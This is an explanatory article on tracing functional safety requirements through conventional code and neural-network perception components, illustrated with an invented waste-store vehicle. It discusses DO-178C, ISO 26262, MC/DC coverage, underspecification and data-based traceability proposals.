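# Traceability of neural-network components to top-level functional safety requirements

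## What a trace from a safety requirement to a component shows

Functional safety is the part of engineering that deals with systems that must work correctly to keep people from harm, such as a car's brake controller or a reactor's protection system. The action that such a system must perform is called its safety function. Before the system goes into service, engineers have to convince an assessor that it will perform that function. For software, this takes many artefacts, including analyses of what could go wrong, requirements, designs, source code and test results. Traceability is the practice of linking these artefacts, and each link is called a trace. With a full set of traces, a reader can start from any requirement and find the part that meets it, or start from any part and find the requirement it was built to meet.

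Neural networks fit this practice badly because their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from code a programmer wrote. Yet they do some jobs, such as recognising a person in a camera image, far better than hand-written programs. To judge how much an engineer loses by using one in a safety system, we first need to know how useful traces are in conventional software.

The example used throughout is invented. A driverless transfer vehicle carries waste packages along the aisles of a nuclear waste store at up to 1 metre per second, and it must stop when a person enters its path. It has two detectors. A laser scanner on the front measures the distance to the nearest object and feeds a short conventional program, the interlock. A camera feeds a neural network that recognises people. The setting is plausible, since Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*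 (2026), a consultancy's report for the UK nuclear regulator, lists vehicles that move nuclear material around a site among the possible applications.

### From the hazard down to a line of code

The chain starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what harm the system could do or fail to prevent. From each hazard they derive a safety function and a top-level requirement on it, which includes how reliably the function must work. Each later step is more specific. In ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, hazard analysis leads to safety goals, then to functional safety requirements, then to technical safety requirements that name particular components, and finally to separate software and hardware requirements. According to *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), test results, analyses and expert opinion supply the evidence that the system meets each goal.

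Engineers usually draw this process as a V. Requirements and design go down the left arm, code sits at the point, and tests go up the right arm, with each level of testing opposite the level of requirement it checks. *Beyond Tradition* (2023) credits the V-model to Paul Rook in the late 1980s. Teams don't always have to work in the order the V suggests. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) points out that DO-178C, the aviation software standard, allows a team to write code first and go back to the requirements later, so long as the end result is coherent.

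DO-178C splits the software part of the chain into two levels of requirements. High-level requirements apply to the software as a whole and come from the system requirements. Low-level requirements are those "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information". The software architecture, which divides the program into components, comes between the two levels because engineers can only break down a requirement on the whole program once they have decided what its components are. For the interlock, they choose three components. One reads the scanner, one decides, and one drives the brake relay. The chain then looks like this.

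| Level | Label | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | H-1 | The moving vehicle strikes a person. |
| Top-level functional safety requirement | SFR-1 | When a person is in its path, the vehicle shall stop before reaching them (with a stated reliability). |
| System requirement | SYS-7 | The brake shall engage within 0.3 s of an object coming within 3 m of the front of the vehicle. |
| High-level requirement | HLR-12 | The interlock shall demand the brake within 0.1 s of the scanner reporting an object nearer than 3 m. |
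| High-level requirement | HLR-13 | The interlock shall demand the brake within 0.1 s of the scanner reporting a fault. |
| Low-level requirement | LLR-31 | The decision component shall set the brake demand to true if the range is below 3000 mm or the scanner fault flag is true. |
| Low-level requirement | LLR-32 | The scheduler shall run the decision component every 50 ms. |

And this is the code for LLR-31:

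```
/* [LLR-31] */
if (range_mm < 3000 || scanner_fault) {
    brake_demand = true;
}
```

Aravantinos and Diehl describe the typical trace as just a comment with a requirement's label, which an engineer types above a function by hand. Larger projects keep the links in a database. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) describes such a setup, in which a tool links written requirements to graphical design models and test cases and generates reports from the links.

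A requirement can link to more than one requirement above or below it. HLR-12 needs both low-level requirements, one for the comparison and one for the timing, and LLR-31 has two parents. HLR-13 covers a scanner fault, which SYS-7 does not mention. An engineer added it after noticing that a dead scanner reports no objects, exactly as a working one does when the aisle is empty. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement. Pothon (2012) explains in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that DO-178C requires the team to write down why such a requirement exists and pass it back to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Tracing is partly meant to make these additions visible.

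### What each direction catches

An inspector can also read the chain upwards. If she opens the file ten years later and wants to know why the number is 3000, the comment leads her to LLR-31, then HLR-12, then SYS-7, where a calculation of stopping distance at full speed produced the 3 metres, and from there to the danger to a person standing in an aisle. She can then judge whether a faster vehicle would need a different number.

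Each direction also catches its own kind of mistake. Suppose that the system requirements include SYS-8, "after a stop, the vehicle shall stay at rest until an operator resets it", and that a reader going down from SYS-8 finds no code. Somebody forgot it. Or suppose that a reader going up from the code meets these lines:

```
if (maintenance_key) {
    brake_demand = false;
}
```

No requirement calls for them. A technician probably found them useful during commissioning, and they let the vehicle drive at a person whenever someone leaves a key turned. Aravantinos and Diehl describe both cases in general terms. A requirement without code often means that someone forgot to implement it, and code that engineers cannot trace may be unnecessary or, worse, may add unwanted functionality. They add that writing links on both sides is easy, but making sure the links cover everything is hard.

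The main standards all require this in some form. DO-178C makes trace data a separate deliverable and, as Pothon notes, now requires links in both directions, though it doesn't prescribe a format. How far down the links must go depends on how much harm the software could do. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US aviation regulator, shows that Level D, the least critical level with any objectives, requires traces from high-level requirements to system requirements, and that the objectives for low-level requirements begin at Level C. At Level A, the most critical, the team must also look for instructions that the compiler added and that match nothing in the source code.

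*Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) reports that, for road vehicles, ISO 26262 requires traces from hardware and software safety requirements to the corresponding architectural designs, while ISO 21448 calls traceability only "desirable". ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that works as built but misses a pedestrian in fog, so the standard most relevant to learned perception has the weakest provision for traceability. IEC 61508, the general standard behind ISO 26262 and several others, lists forward and backward traceability among its software techniques and recommends them more strongly as the integrity level (the grade of rigour a safety function needs) rises.

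### Structural coverage as a check on the links

A programmer could defeat the upward reading by typing [LLR-31] above the maintenance-key lines. Tests offer a way to catch this. Structural coverage measures which parts of the code a set of tests has exercised, and it comes in grades, which Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, define. Three tests of the interlock are enough to show the difference:

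| Test | Nearest object | Scanner fault | Brake demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 m | no | no |
| B | 2 m | no | yes |
| C | 5 m | yes | yes |

Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, and test B alone achieves that. Decision coverage also requires each decision to come out both true and false, which takes A and B. Neither would reveal a program that ignored the fault flag. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires the tester to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the others stay fixed. Comparing A with B shows this for the range, and comparing A with C shows it for the fault flag. The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of conditions, n, whereas trying every combination would take 2ⁿ tests. DO-178C requires MC/DC only at Level A, and LDRA, a vendor of testing tools, reports that IEC 61508 and its derivatives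 recommend it at their highest integrity levels.

Coverage helps check tracing because, as Pothon explains, DO-178C counts only tests written from requirements. No requirement mentions a maintenance key, so no such test turns it, and the coverage tool reports a line that never ran, whatever label the programmer typed above it. The team then has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. DO-178C calls code that exists through error "extraneous" and requires the team to remove it, with narrow exceptions. Code left unused on purpose, such as code for another model of the vehicle, may stay if it traces to a requirement and a mechanism keeps it from running by accident.

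In a real case, Dupuy and Leveson tested the attitude control software of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite, first with functional tests and then with extra tests to reach MC/DC. The program had about 6,000 lines of C. The functional tests had not exercised parts of it, mostly error handling, because nobody had simulated a failed magnetometer or a fault on the sensor bus. The analysis also found a function for limiting magnetic torque that no other code called. The team concluded that it was unnecessary because another function already did the job, and also removed other unreachable code. The extra tests found important errors that the functional ones had missed, and took about 40% of total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson stress that this is only one satellite, but companies seldom publish such data. They also concede to critics of MC/DC that the criterion concerns the logic of the code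 and has no direct connection to the safety requirements. Coverage can show that code lacks a tested purpose, but only the trace from the code up to the safety requirements can show whether that purpose matters for safety.

### Tracing, verification, explanation and provenance

People often confuse tracing with verification, which checks that an artefact does what its requirement demands. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes the aim of verification as software that implements the intended function completely and correctly while avoiding unintended function. Tracing helps by showing testers which requirement to test against, but a correctly traced component can still fail to meet its requirement. In the HETE-2 software, one threshold should have been 0.0017453 radians per second, but the code had 1.7453, a thousand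 times too large. A trace from that constant to its requirement would still have been correct, and it took a test to find the error. For this reason, DO-178C keeps tracing and verification separate. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, compliance with higher-level requirements, accuracy and consistency, and traceability are three claims, each with its own evidence.

An explanation, in the sense that matters for neural networks, accounts for one output on one occasion. For example, the vehicle braked at five past two because the scanner read 2,870 millimetres. The trace on that line of code is the same on every occasion and gives the reason the comparison is there. In conventional software, an engineer who has the trace and the code can usually work out the explanation too, which may be why the two ideas rarely needed separate names.

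Provenance is the record of which inputs, tools and versions produced an artefact. For the interlock, it would identify the source files and compiler that produced version 4.2 of the program. Tracing depends on this record. Holloway and Graydon observe that without baselines, which are fixed and labelled sets of versions, nobody could establish which items had informed the making of which others. They also observe that a different version of a compiler may produce slightly different code from the same source. But a file can have a complete provenance record and serve no requirement. This distinction matters for neural networks because their provenance is fairly easy to obtain.

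### What a trace does not prove

A trace, such as a label above a line of code, records that somebody claimed a justification, but it doesn't contain the reasoning. Aravantinos and Diehl see traces as a pragmatic substitute for the proper argument that engineers would like to give, though one that at least forces people to think about that argument. An engineer can type the wrong label, and nothing in the standards stops a team from adding all its traces in the final week, when it may be tempted to find some requirement for every function.

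*ReqToCode* (2026) proposes building trace links into the code base, so that the team's ordinary build system detects links that are broken or that have gone stale because the requirement changed. This is useful because a good set of traces often deteriorates as links go stale. Even when a link is current, a reviewer still has to decide whether the code serves the requirement.

A more serious weakness is that a trace cannot show whether the requirement at the top of the chain is right. Suppose that whoever calculated the 3 metres in SYS-7 used the stopping distance of an empty vehicle, and that a loaded one needs 4. Every trace in the table would still be sound and every test would pass, but a loaded vehicle could hit someone. Holloway and Graydon found the same dependence throughout DO-178C. Its argument that correct software is safe holds only if a separate safety process has supplied the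 right requirements. Otherwise, a team that follows the standard may correctly implement bad requirements. They also looked in DO-178C and its supporting document for reasons to think that compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability are together sufficient, and found none. The case for tracing in aviation therefore rests on long practice and on broad agreement among experts that its objectives are needed, though they agree much less about why.

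A trace is modestly useful. It gives a reviewer a specific claim about a specific piece of code, which she can check only if she can read both the requirement and the code.

### How engineers build a neural network

The vehicle's other detector is built differently. Engineers first collect tens of thousands of images from the store, showing people standing, crouching and half hidden behind packages, as well as empty aisles. Annotators label the images by drawing a box around each person. The engineers split the labelled images into a training set, a validation set for comparing designs during development, and a test set that they hold back until the end. They then choose an architecture, which is a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function. The first layer takes in the pixels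 and the last outputs the positions of boxes. The engineers also write a loss function, which compares the network's boxes with the annotators' and returns a single number L that measures the network's error.

Training then sets the weights. They usually start at random values. A software framework runs a batch of images through the network, computes the loss, and works out for each weight w how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

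w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, fixes the size of the step. The framework repeats this many thousands of times. If the results on the validation set disappoint, the engineers change the architecture or the settings and train again, and Aravantinos and Diehl describe this trial and error as intrinsic to the work. At the end the engineers measure the network once on the test set and export it. What goes into the vehicle is a fairly short program that carries out the layers, which an engineer wrote, and a file of perhaps several million weights, which no engineer did. The images, the labels and the loss function stay behind. Some systems go on adjusting their weights in service, but Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to show that every possible change would be safe, and the weights in the transfer vehicle stay fixed from the day it enters the store.

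## Why the trace breaks at a learned component

An inspector who wants to know why the interlock contains the number 3000 can follow the labels up to the danger to a person in an aisle. If she picks a number from the camera's weights file, say 0.0173, she can find out which training run produced it but not what it is for.

The explanation has five steps. Engineers use neural networks for tasks that nobody can specify completely. They therefore cannot refine the high-level requirements into low-level ones. The training data becomes the working specification, and it may disagree with the written one. Training sets the weights, so no engineer chose any of them to serve a requirement. When the network fails, engineers cannot trace the failure to a particular part and repair it. All five steps apply to the camera, but some are weaker than they look, and the problems begin well before the trace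 reaches the weights.

### Tasks that nobody can specify completely

Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" They cite evidence that rules only partly capture human categories like this one, and that examples have to supply the rest. ISO 26262 nevertheless assumes that engineers can specify every component completely. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports a common conclusion that engineers cannot fully specify perception, except by defining a training set, and so cannot fully verify it. Adelard adds that if engineers had a deterministic way to find the right output for every input, they could probably build the function without AI.

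The requirement "report a person in the path" is still clear most of the time. Almost anyone can look at a photograph from the store and tell whether a person is standing in the aisle, though there are awkward cases, such as an arm reaching round a package or a life-size figure on a safety poster. But nobody can write the same requirement in terms of the camera's output. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a list of three million numbers, and a person can appear anywhere in it, at any size and in any clothes. The interlock did not have this problem because its input, a distance in millimetres, is the quantity that the requirement is about.

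Some neural networks do have a complete specification. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, for example, learned to reproduce a table of known answers. Perception tasks lack one, but engineers can write partial specifications for them, such as a rule that shifting the whole image by one pixel should not stop the network from detecting a person. Salay and Czarnecki think such rules could partly fill the gap. The missing specification is therefore a problem with perception tasks, and it affects neural networks only because engineers so often use them for perception.

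### The missing low-level requirements

Suppose that the team gives the camera this high-level requirement:

HLR-20: The detector shall report any person within 3 m of the front of the vehicle.

Somebody then has to refine the requirement until a programmer can write code from it. A first attempt might be LLR-40, "the detector shall report a person when the image contains an upright shape between 1.4 and 2 m tall with a rounded top". A programmer could implement that, but the vehicle would stop for gas cylinders and drive at a technician kneeling to read a label. Somebody could add a rule for kneeling, then one for people carrying boxes, and so on with no obvious end.

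Aravantinos and Diehl argue that this is normal, because engineers turn to networks for functions they have not managed to divide into smaller ones that they could program by hand. In computer vision, networks outperformed decades of hand-made attempts. They stress that the difficulty comes more from the functions people give to networks than from the networks themselves, and LLR-40 supports this. Every line of the hand-written detector would trace correctly to LLR-40, but LLR-40 would not trace correctly to HLR-20, because an upright shape with a rounded top is a poor definition of a person. Replacing the network with ordinary code would therefore only move the break up one level.

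In place of low-level requirements and a software architecture, Aravantinos and Diehl put the information that a training framework needs to produce the network. For the two detectors on the vehicle, that gives:

| | Interlock | Camera detector |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirement | HLR-12 | HLR-20 |
| Basis for the implementation | LLR-31, LLR-32 and the software architecture | Labelled images, network architecture, training settings |
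| Software in the vehicle | A few lines of C | A short program for the layers, and several million weights |
| Low-level tests | Tests A, B and C | None |
| Acceptable test result | Every test passes | A percentage |

The last row affects the wording of HLR-20. Adelard points out that an AI component will give a wrong answer on some inputs, so it will fail any requirement written in absolute terms. "Any person" is an absolute term, so the team would have to replace it with a stated detection rate under stated conditions, and then justify that rate to the people who walk in the aisles.

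How much the missing level matters also depends on how critical the software is. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) accepts that a machine-learned model cannot meet DO-178C's tracing objectives. But its proposed process treats the model as replacing low-level requirements only, and DO-178C sets no objectives for those at Level D, so the gap formally disappears. This reading of the standard is fair and may allow some useful minor functions, but it is little help with the transfer vehicle, where a missed detection could kill someone.

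### Training data as the specification

In Adelard's account, refinement stops at a written requirement such as "identify humans in an image". The team then assembles images and the correct output for each. Because this data drives the network's behaviour, it becomes the specification in practice. Adelard expects inconsistencies between the requirement as the designer understands it and as the data represents it.

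A sensible labelling decision can unintentionally add an exception to a safety requirement. Suppose annotators cannot draw a tidy box around a hand or a boot, so their supervisor tells them to skip anyone who is less than a quarter visible. Each picture of a boot sticking out from behind a package then counts as a picture of an empty aisle, and the loss function penalises the network for reporting a person there. SFR-1, the top-level requirement that the vehicle stop before reaching a person, has no exception for people behind packages. The labelling instructions added one, and a safety assessor might never read them.

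*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) offers a partial answer. Engineers can meet the standard's assumption at some of the levels of specification that machine learning involves. For example, they can write detailed requirements for the data behind "identify pedestrians" and check the data against them. A requirement for 500 labelled images of mostly hidden people would have exposed the supervisor's rule at once. But this check verifies only the images, not the network installed in the vehicle.

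Salay and Czarnecki point out that a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, whereas a training set contains only its own examples, with no guarantee that they represent the rest. LLR-31 specifies what the interlock must do at 2,999 millimetres even if nobody ever tests that distance, but a picture of a man kneeling by a blue drum specifies, strictly speaking, only what the network should do with that picture. They also reject the idea that training is a form of verification. Training fits the network to the data, so good results on the same data are not independent evidence.

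### Equal test scores, different networks

If the data is a specification, it may be an incomplete one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Such models may behave very differently on data from other sources.

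One of their simpler examples is a model of an epidemic. The number of infected people, I, changes according to

dI/dt = β · (S/N) · I − I/D

where β is the transmission rate, D the average length of an infection in days, and S/N the share of the population still susceptible. Early on, S/N is close to 1, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts can reveal only that difference. With β = 0.5 and D = 5 the rate is 0.3 a day. With β = 0.4 and D = 10 it is also 0.3. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, yet the first predicts that about 23% of people will be infected at the peak and the second about 40%. D'Amour and colleagues found fits whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and the arbitrary starting point of the fitting procedure decided which one came out.

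They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the random choices made in training. On the standard test they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photos, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated photos. The same pattern appeared in 30 copies of a larger classifier that had first trained on a far bigger collection. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of retinal camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

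The pixelation result is less alarming than it looks because, at 19.7% accuracy, all 50 copies were failing too badly for anyone to deploy them in such conditions. On images with altered brightness, where accuracy averaged 60.7%, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. The disagreement on undamaged photos is more worrying. Any two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers to 16% of these photos on average, although their accuracy was practically the same. On ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 51%. For the transfer vehicle, this suggests that two networks with the same miss rate on the test set could miss different people.

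Those classifiers are old, but researchers have found similar effects in current systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six training runs of a speech recogniser differed by 0.04 percentage points in word error rate on test speech from the training domain, and by 8.57 points on recordings from another collection. The run with the lowest error rate on the training domain had the highest on the other collection.

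Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Losing the name before the box*, studied a case closer to the camera. They took object detectors pretrained on a broad image collection, adapted them to a narrow task with 247 images, and measured how often the detectors still put a box around objects outside the task. For a detector called YOLOX, five training runs with different random seeds differed by only 2.25 points on this measure, though the run most accurate on the task did worst. Detectors adapted by two methods had equal accuracy on the task but put boxes around 61% and 73% of the other objects. This was the widest gap they found, and one of the two results came from blending old and new weights rather than from a second training run. Still, no test on the task's own images could have distinguished the two.

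Variation between seeds also weakens the case for choosing one network over another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations based on medical imaging to show that this variation increases the evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another. If engineers adopt a new architecture because it scores slightly better, the improvement may come from the seed rather than the architecture.

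Suppose that everybody in the training images from the waste store wears orange overalls. A network that responds to orange and a network that responds to human shape could score the same on held-out images, because everybody in those wears orange too. The difference appears when a visitor walks in wearing a grey coat. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the shortcut scores better than the right method. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they have judged cancerous, and a classifier that uses the ink will do better in testing than one that ignores it. In the store, the network that responds to human shape could have scored just as well, but nothing in the data favoured it during training.

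Aravantinos and Diehl include the random seed among the settings needed to reproduce a trained network exactly. The camera's working specification is therefore incomplete without the seed, even though nobody had a reason for choosing that particular number.

### Weights without a purpose

Adelard illustrates the break with a diagram of the V-model adapted to AI. The usual steps appear on both arms, but at the AI element there is no step for deriving detailed requirements and tracing them into the implementation. Many of the checks that normally give confidence in a design depend on that trace, so engineers cannot carry them out.

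Engineers choose the images, the labels and the loss function for a purpose, but training does not carry that purpose through to individual weights. The final value of any one weight is its random starting value plus many thousands of small training steps, some due to images of kneeling technicians, some to images of empty aisles and some to labelling mistakes. Aravantinos and Diehl consider linking each weight to the images that influenced it most, which a training framework could do automatically. They reject the idea because the links would show only where a weight's value came from. Nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron (one of the small computing units that make up a layer), so a reviewer would learn nothing from them. Researchers do look for roles inside a network after training, but they are trying to discover a purpose, whereas an ordinary trace records one that an engineer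 had in mind.

Structural coverage also fails to reveal unwanted behavior here. In the interlock, it exposed the maintenance-key lines because no test ran them. The camera's program sends every image through every layer, so a single picture of an empty aisle executes nearly all the code. An unwanted response to orange would be in the weights, which a coverage tool does not measure.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives a different diagnosis. The 2026 paper argues that tracing under DO-178C assumes deterministic behaviour, and that a neural network lacks it. It quotes a report by the European aviation regulator and the company Daedalean, which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". That description is apt, since a requirement on the camera can set a detection rate but not the output for each image. But the network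 itself does not behave randomly. With fixed weights, it gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, as Adelard notes of AI components generally. An inspector could therefore reproduce a detection by rerunning the network, but this would not explain why the network made it.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 would still apply when a component lacks a specification or a readable implementation. They gave double weight to highly recommended methods. If the implementation is readable but has no specification, 50% of verification and 52% of testing remain. If there is a specification but nobody can read the implementation, the shares are 26% and 97%. The camera's network has both problems, a combination they do not score. Since a method would have to work under both conditions, at most 26% of verification and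 52% of testing could remain. These figures are only a rough guide to the loss in safety, because they are weighted counts of methods and some methods find many more mistakes than others.

### Failures without a faulty part

If a programmer typed 300 instead of 3000 in LLR-31's code, the interlock would ignore every object between 0.3 and 3 metres. Engineers call this a systematic failure, because the same situation produces it every time. Once someone found the wrong number, they could list the situations it affected and fix them all by correcting it. A brake relay wearing out is a random failure. Engineers can't predict when a particular relay will fail, but they can estimate the failure rate from a large number of relays.

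Adelard considers a network's failures systematic in principle, because an image that causes a failure once will cause it again. But nobody can describe in advance which images those are, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat the failures as if they were random. This gives engineers a number to work with, but many of the established techniques for random failures trace a system's failure to failures of its parts, and a network has no parts that engineers can use in this way. Adelard regards attributing a failure to particular weights as often very difficult or even meaningless. It also avoids the word "fault" for AI components, since a fault presupposes an engineered design, and uses "error" for any behaviour that departs from the design intent.

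Treating the failures as random can also mislead. Suppose the network misses a person in 1 image out of 100. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing someone in ten consecutive images would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But ten consecutive images of a technician kneeling motionless beside a drum are nearly identical, so if the network misses her in the first, it will probably miss her in the other nine.

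Correcting the error is no easier. The engineers can add pictures of kneeling people to the training data and retrain the network, but this may change its outputs for other images, so they have to repeat all the tests. Adelard concludes that removing every error from an AI component is effectively impossible.

Engineers can still do some failure analysis. They can treat the whole network as one part that either misses a person or reports one who is not there, and work out how each failure would affect the vehicle. The trace still runs from the hazard down to HLR-20, and it resumes in the conventional code that turns a reported box into a brake demand. It breaks only inside the network, but the network does the hardest part of the job.

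For a nuclear site in the UK, this gap affects both legs of the safety justification for a computer-based system. The first leg, production excellence, is a demonstration that the developers did good work at every stage, from the first specification to the commissioned system. The second, independent confidence building, is a separate and thorough assessment of whether the finished system is fit for purpose.

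Adelard sees two obstacles to production excellence. AI development changes so quickly that any statement of good practice may soon be out of date. Even a settled standard might achieve little, because good practice works largely by letting each stage of development find and remove the faults of earlier stages, which requires people to follow the design intent from one stage to the next. Independent assessors can still use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to prove that the code that implements the layers will not crash. For the trained weights, they can often do little more than feed in images and look at the outputs. With conventional software, testers concentrate on boundary values, such as 2,999 and 3,000 millimetres, and rely on orderly behaviour between boundaries. Adelard reports that AI algorithms have shown defects far from any boundary that a tester would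 expect.

Each leg is meant to hold if the other is weak. For the camera, both would rely heavily on test images. If the developers and the assessors each photographed the same staff in the same orange overalls, both legs would lack evidence about other people and other clothing.

### Hollow traces in conventional software

A sceptic could object that this compares networks with ideal traceability. If a real project's traces are unreliable because its engineers entered the labels carelessly or let them go out of date, the project may lose very little by switching to a network.

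The objection is partly right. A complete set of labels is weak evidence of safety, and a team whose traces were already poor loses little by losing them. But an inspector who distrusts a label in the interlock can read the maintenance-key lines and LLR-31, see that they are unrelated, and have the lines removed. She could check any label she chose this way, though not every label in a large program. Aravantinos and Diehl draw a similar contrast between neural networks and code generators, which write conventional code automatically. Engineers also need an argument before they trust generated code, but a person can inspect and understand that code, unlike a network's weights.

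The sceptic's case is stronger for the hand-written person detector. Its traces from code to LLR-40 would be complete and its tests could all pass, yet the vehicle would still drive at the kneeling technician. A network that stopped the vehicle for her would be safer, even though nobody could trace any of its weights. The missing trace is therefore a good reason to demand other evidence for the network, or to make the vehicle's safety depend less on it, rather than to go back to hand-written vision code.

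## Tracing requirements to data, tests and design decisions

Nobody can say what a single weight in the camera's network is for, so engineers can't trace it to a requirement. Several proposals instead use records of why the engineers photographed a kneeling technician, which tests the network passed, and why they kept one version of it and dropped another. Draft aviation rules now build on the same idea.

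### Dividing the operating domain into parts

Tracing HLR-20, the requirement to report any person within 3 metres, directly to the training images is nearly worthless, though it is the easiest trace to write. Every image of a person would link to the same requirement, so the link would not show why the team included one image rather than another. Aravantinos and Diehl make this point about a requirement to recognise obstacles in an urban setting, where every image is urban. They therefore put a new artefact, the domain coverage model, between the requirement and the data. It divides the operating domain into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image links to the part it shows, which in turn links to the requirement.

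For the camera, the team might divide the domain by lighting, posture and how much of the person is visible. "Mostly hidden" means that less than a quarter of the person shows, which is the class that the annotators' supervisor had told them to skip. With test results added, the invented figures look like this:

| Factor | Class | Training images | Test images | People detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
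| Lighting | Full | 32,100 | 3,230 | 97.7% |
| | Dim | 7,900 | 770 | 95.8% |
| Posture | Standing | 33,400 | 3,320 | 98.1% |
| | Kneeling | 6,100 | 620 | 94.4% |
| | Lying | 500 | 60 | 86.7% |
| Visibility | Full | 28,200 | 2,790 | 98.6% |
| | Partly hidden | 10,600 | 1,070 | 96.4% |
| | Mostly hidden | 1,200 | 140 | 79.3% |
| All | | 40,000 | 4,000 | 97.3% |

If the team has rewritten HLR-20 to require a detection rate of 95%, the network passes overall but falls short for people who are kneeling, lying or mostly hidden. Somebody then has to decide whether the 95% applies to the average or to each class, a question that might never have come up without the table.

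Every class in the table has some images, but classes can also occur together. The next table gives the number of test images for each combination, with the detection rate in brackets.

| Lighting and posture | Fully visible | Partly hidden | Mostly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full light, standing | 1,800 (99.5%) | 700 (98%) | 100 (85%) |
| Full light, kneeling | 400 (97%) | 150 (94%) | 20 (60%) |
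| Full light, lying | 50 (90%) | 10 (70%) | 0 |
| Dim light, standing | 500 (98%) | 200 (95%) | 20 (70%) |
| Dim light, kneeling | 40 (90%) | 10 (80%) | 0 |
| Dim light, lying | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the 18 cells are empty. The network may well detect a person lying in dim light, but the team has no evidence either way and has to find out why the cells are empty. If the team forgot the case, it can stage the scene and take photographs. If it believes the case cannot occur, perhaps because site rules keep people out when the main lights fail, it has to record that assumption. The vehicle's safety then depends on people obeying the rule, and a technician could still fall during the power cut and lie injured in the area.

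Results from cells with few images also need careful interpretation. Eight detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%. If all ten images come from one video of one man, they amount to little more than a single test.

### How quickly the combinations multiply

With k factors, where factor i has vᵢ classes, the number of cells is

N = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

The store has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cells. Adding four kinds of clothing, three distances and four directions the person might face gives 864. Ten factors with three classes each give 59,049 cells, and at 100 test images per cell the team would need almost six million images.

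Testers often settle for pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of classes from different factors to occur together at least once. The minimum number of tests is at least the product of the numbers of classes in the two largest factors, so as few as 16 of the 864 combinations might be enough. In the store, pairwise coverage would expose the missing images of people lying in dim light, but not the missing images of people who are kneeling, mostly hidden and in dim light, because any two of those three conditions occur together elsewhere in the table.

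The team also has to choose how finely to divide each factor. Aravantinos and Diehl suggest that a part with too many images is too coarse to justify any of them, and that a part with too few is so fine that the team will never fill it. They let each project define "too many" and "too few", and they let the team revise the model after collecting the data. Allowing revisions is realistic because nobody can foresee every useful distinction, but it is easy to abuse. If the team merged "kneeling" and "lying" into "low posture", four of the five empty cells would disappear without the team collecting any new images.

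The SAFECOMP conference on computer safety rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl printed the reviews at the end of it. One reviewer thought that the domain coverage model looked much like existing models of operating conditions and test scenarios. Another objected that it gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its high-level requirement. That objection is correct for traces to training images, because a team could add 10,000 pictures of people lying down and the network could still miss a person lying down in a new picture. Test results for each cell partly answer the objection, because they measure the network's performance, but only on the images in the test set.

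### Tracing each version to the one before

The architecture and training settings also need some justification, which the domain coverage model does not provide. Engineers mostly choose them by trial and error, so Aravantinos and Diehl propose recording the trials. The team chooses one metric in advance, such as the share of people detected, and traces every new version of the network to the version it replaced and to both versions' scores. If the team changes the metric during the project, it has to check the whole chain again.

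This history of changes is often the only record of why a network has its present form. Ordinary software does not need such a history because a reviewer can judge the code as it stands. The reviewer who doubted the domain coverage model called this proposal an excellent combination of design and testing traceability.

Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer can cheat by delivering only the final version and claiming that it was a lucky first attempt. An assessor could prevent this by requiring every project to start from a catalogue of approved simple networks. But the developer could then trace the final version directly to the simple one and leave out everything in between, so the assessor would also have to limit the size of each change, perhaps to one layer at a time. That limit would block designs that show their benefit only after several new layers. Suppliers may also refuse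 to reveal a history that contains their trade secrets. If a network was trained on another task before the project began, as many object detectors are, the trace cannot include those early steps because they have no connection to the requirement.

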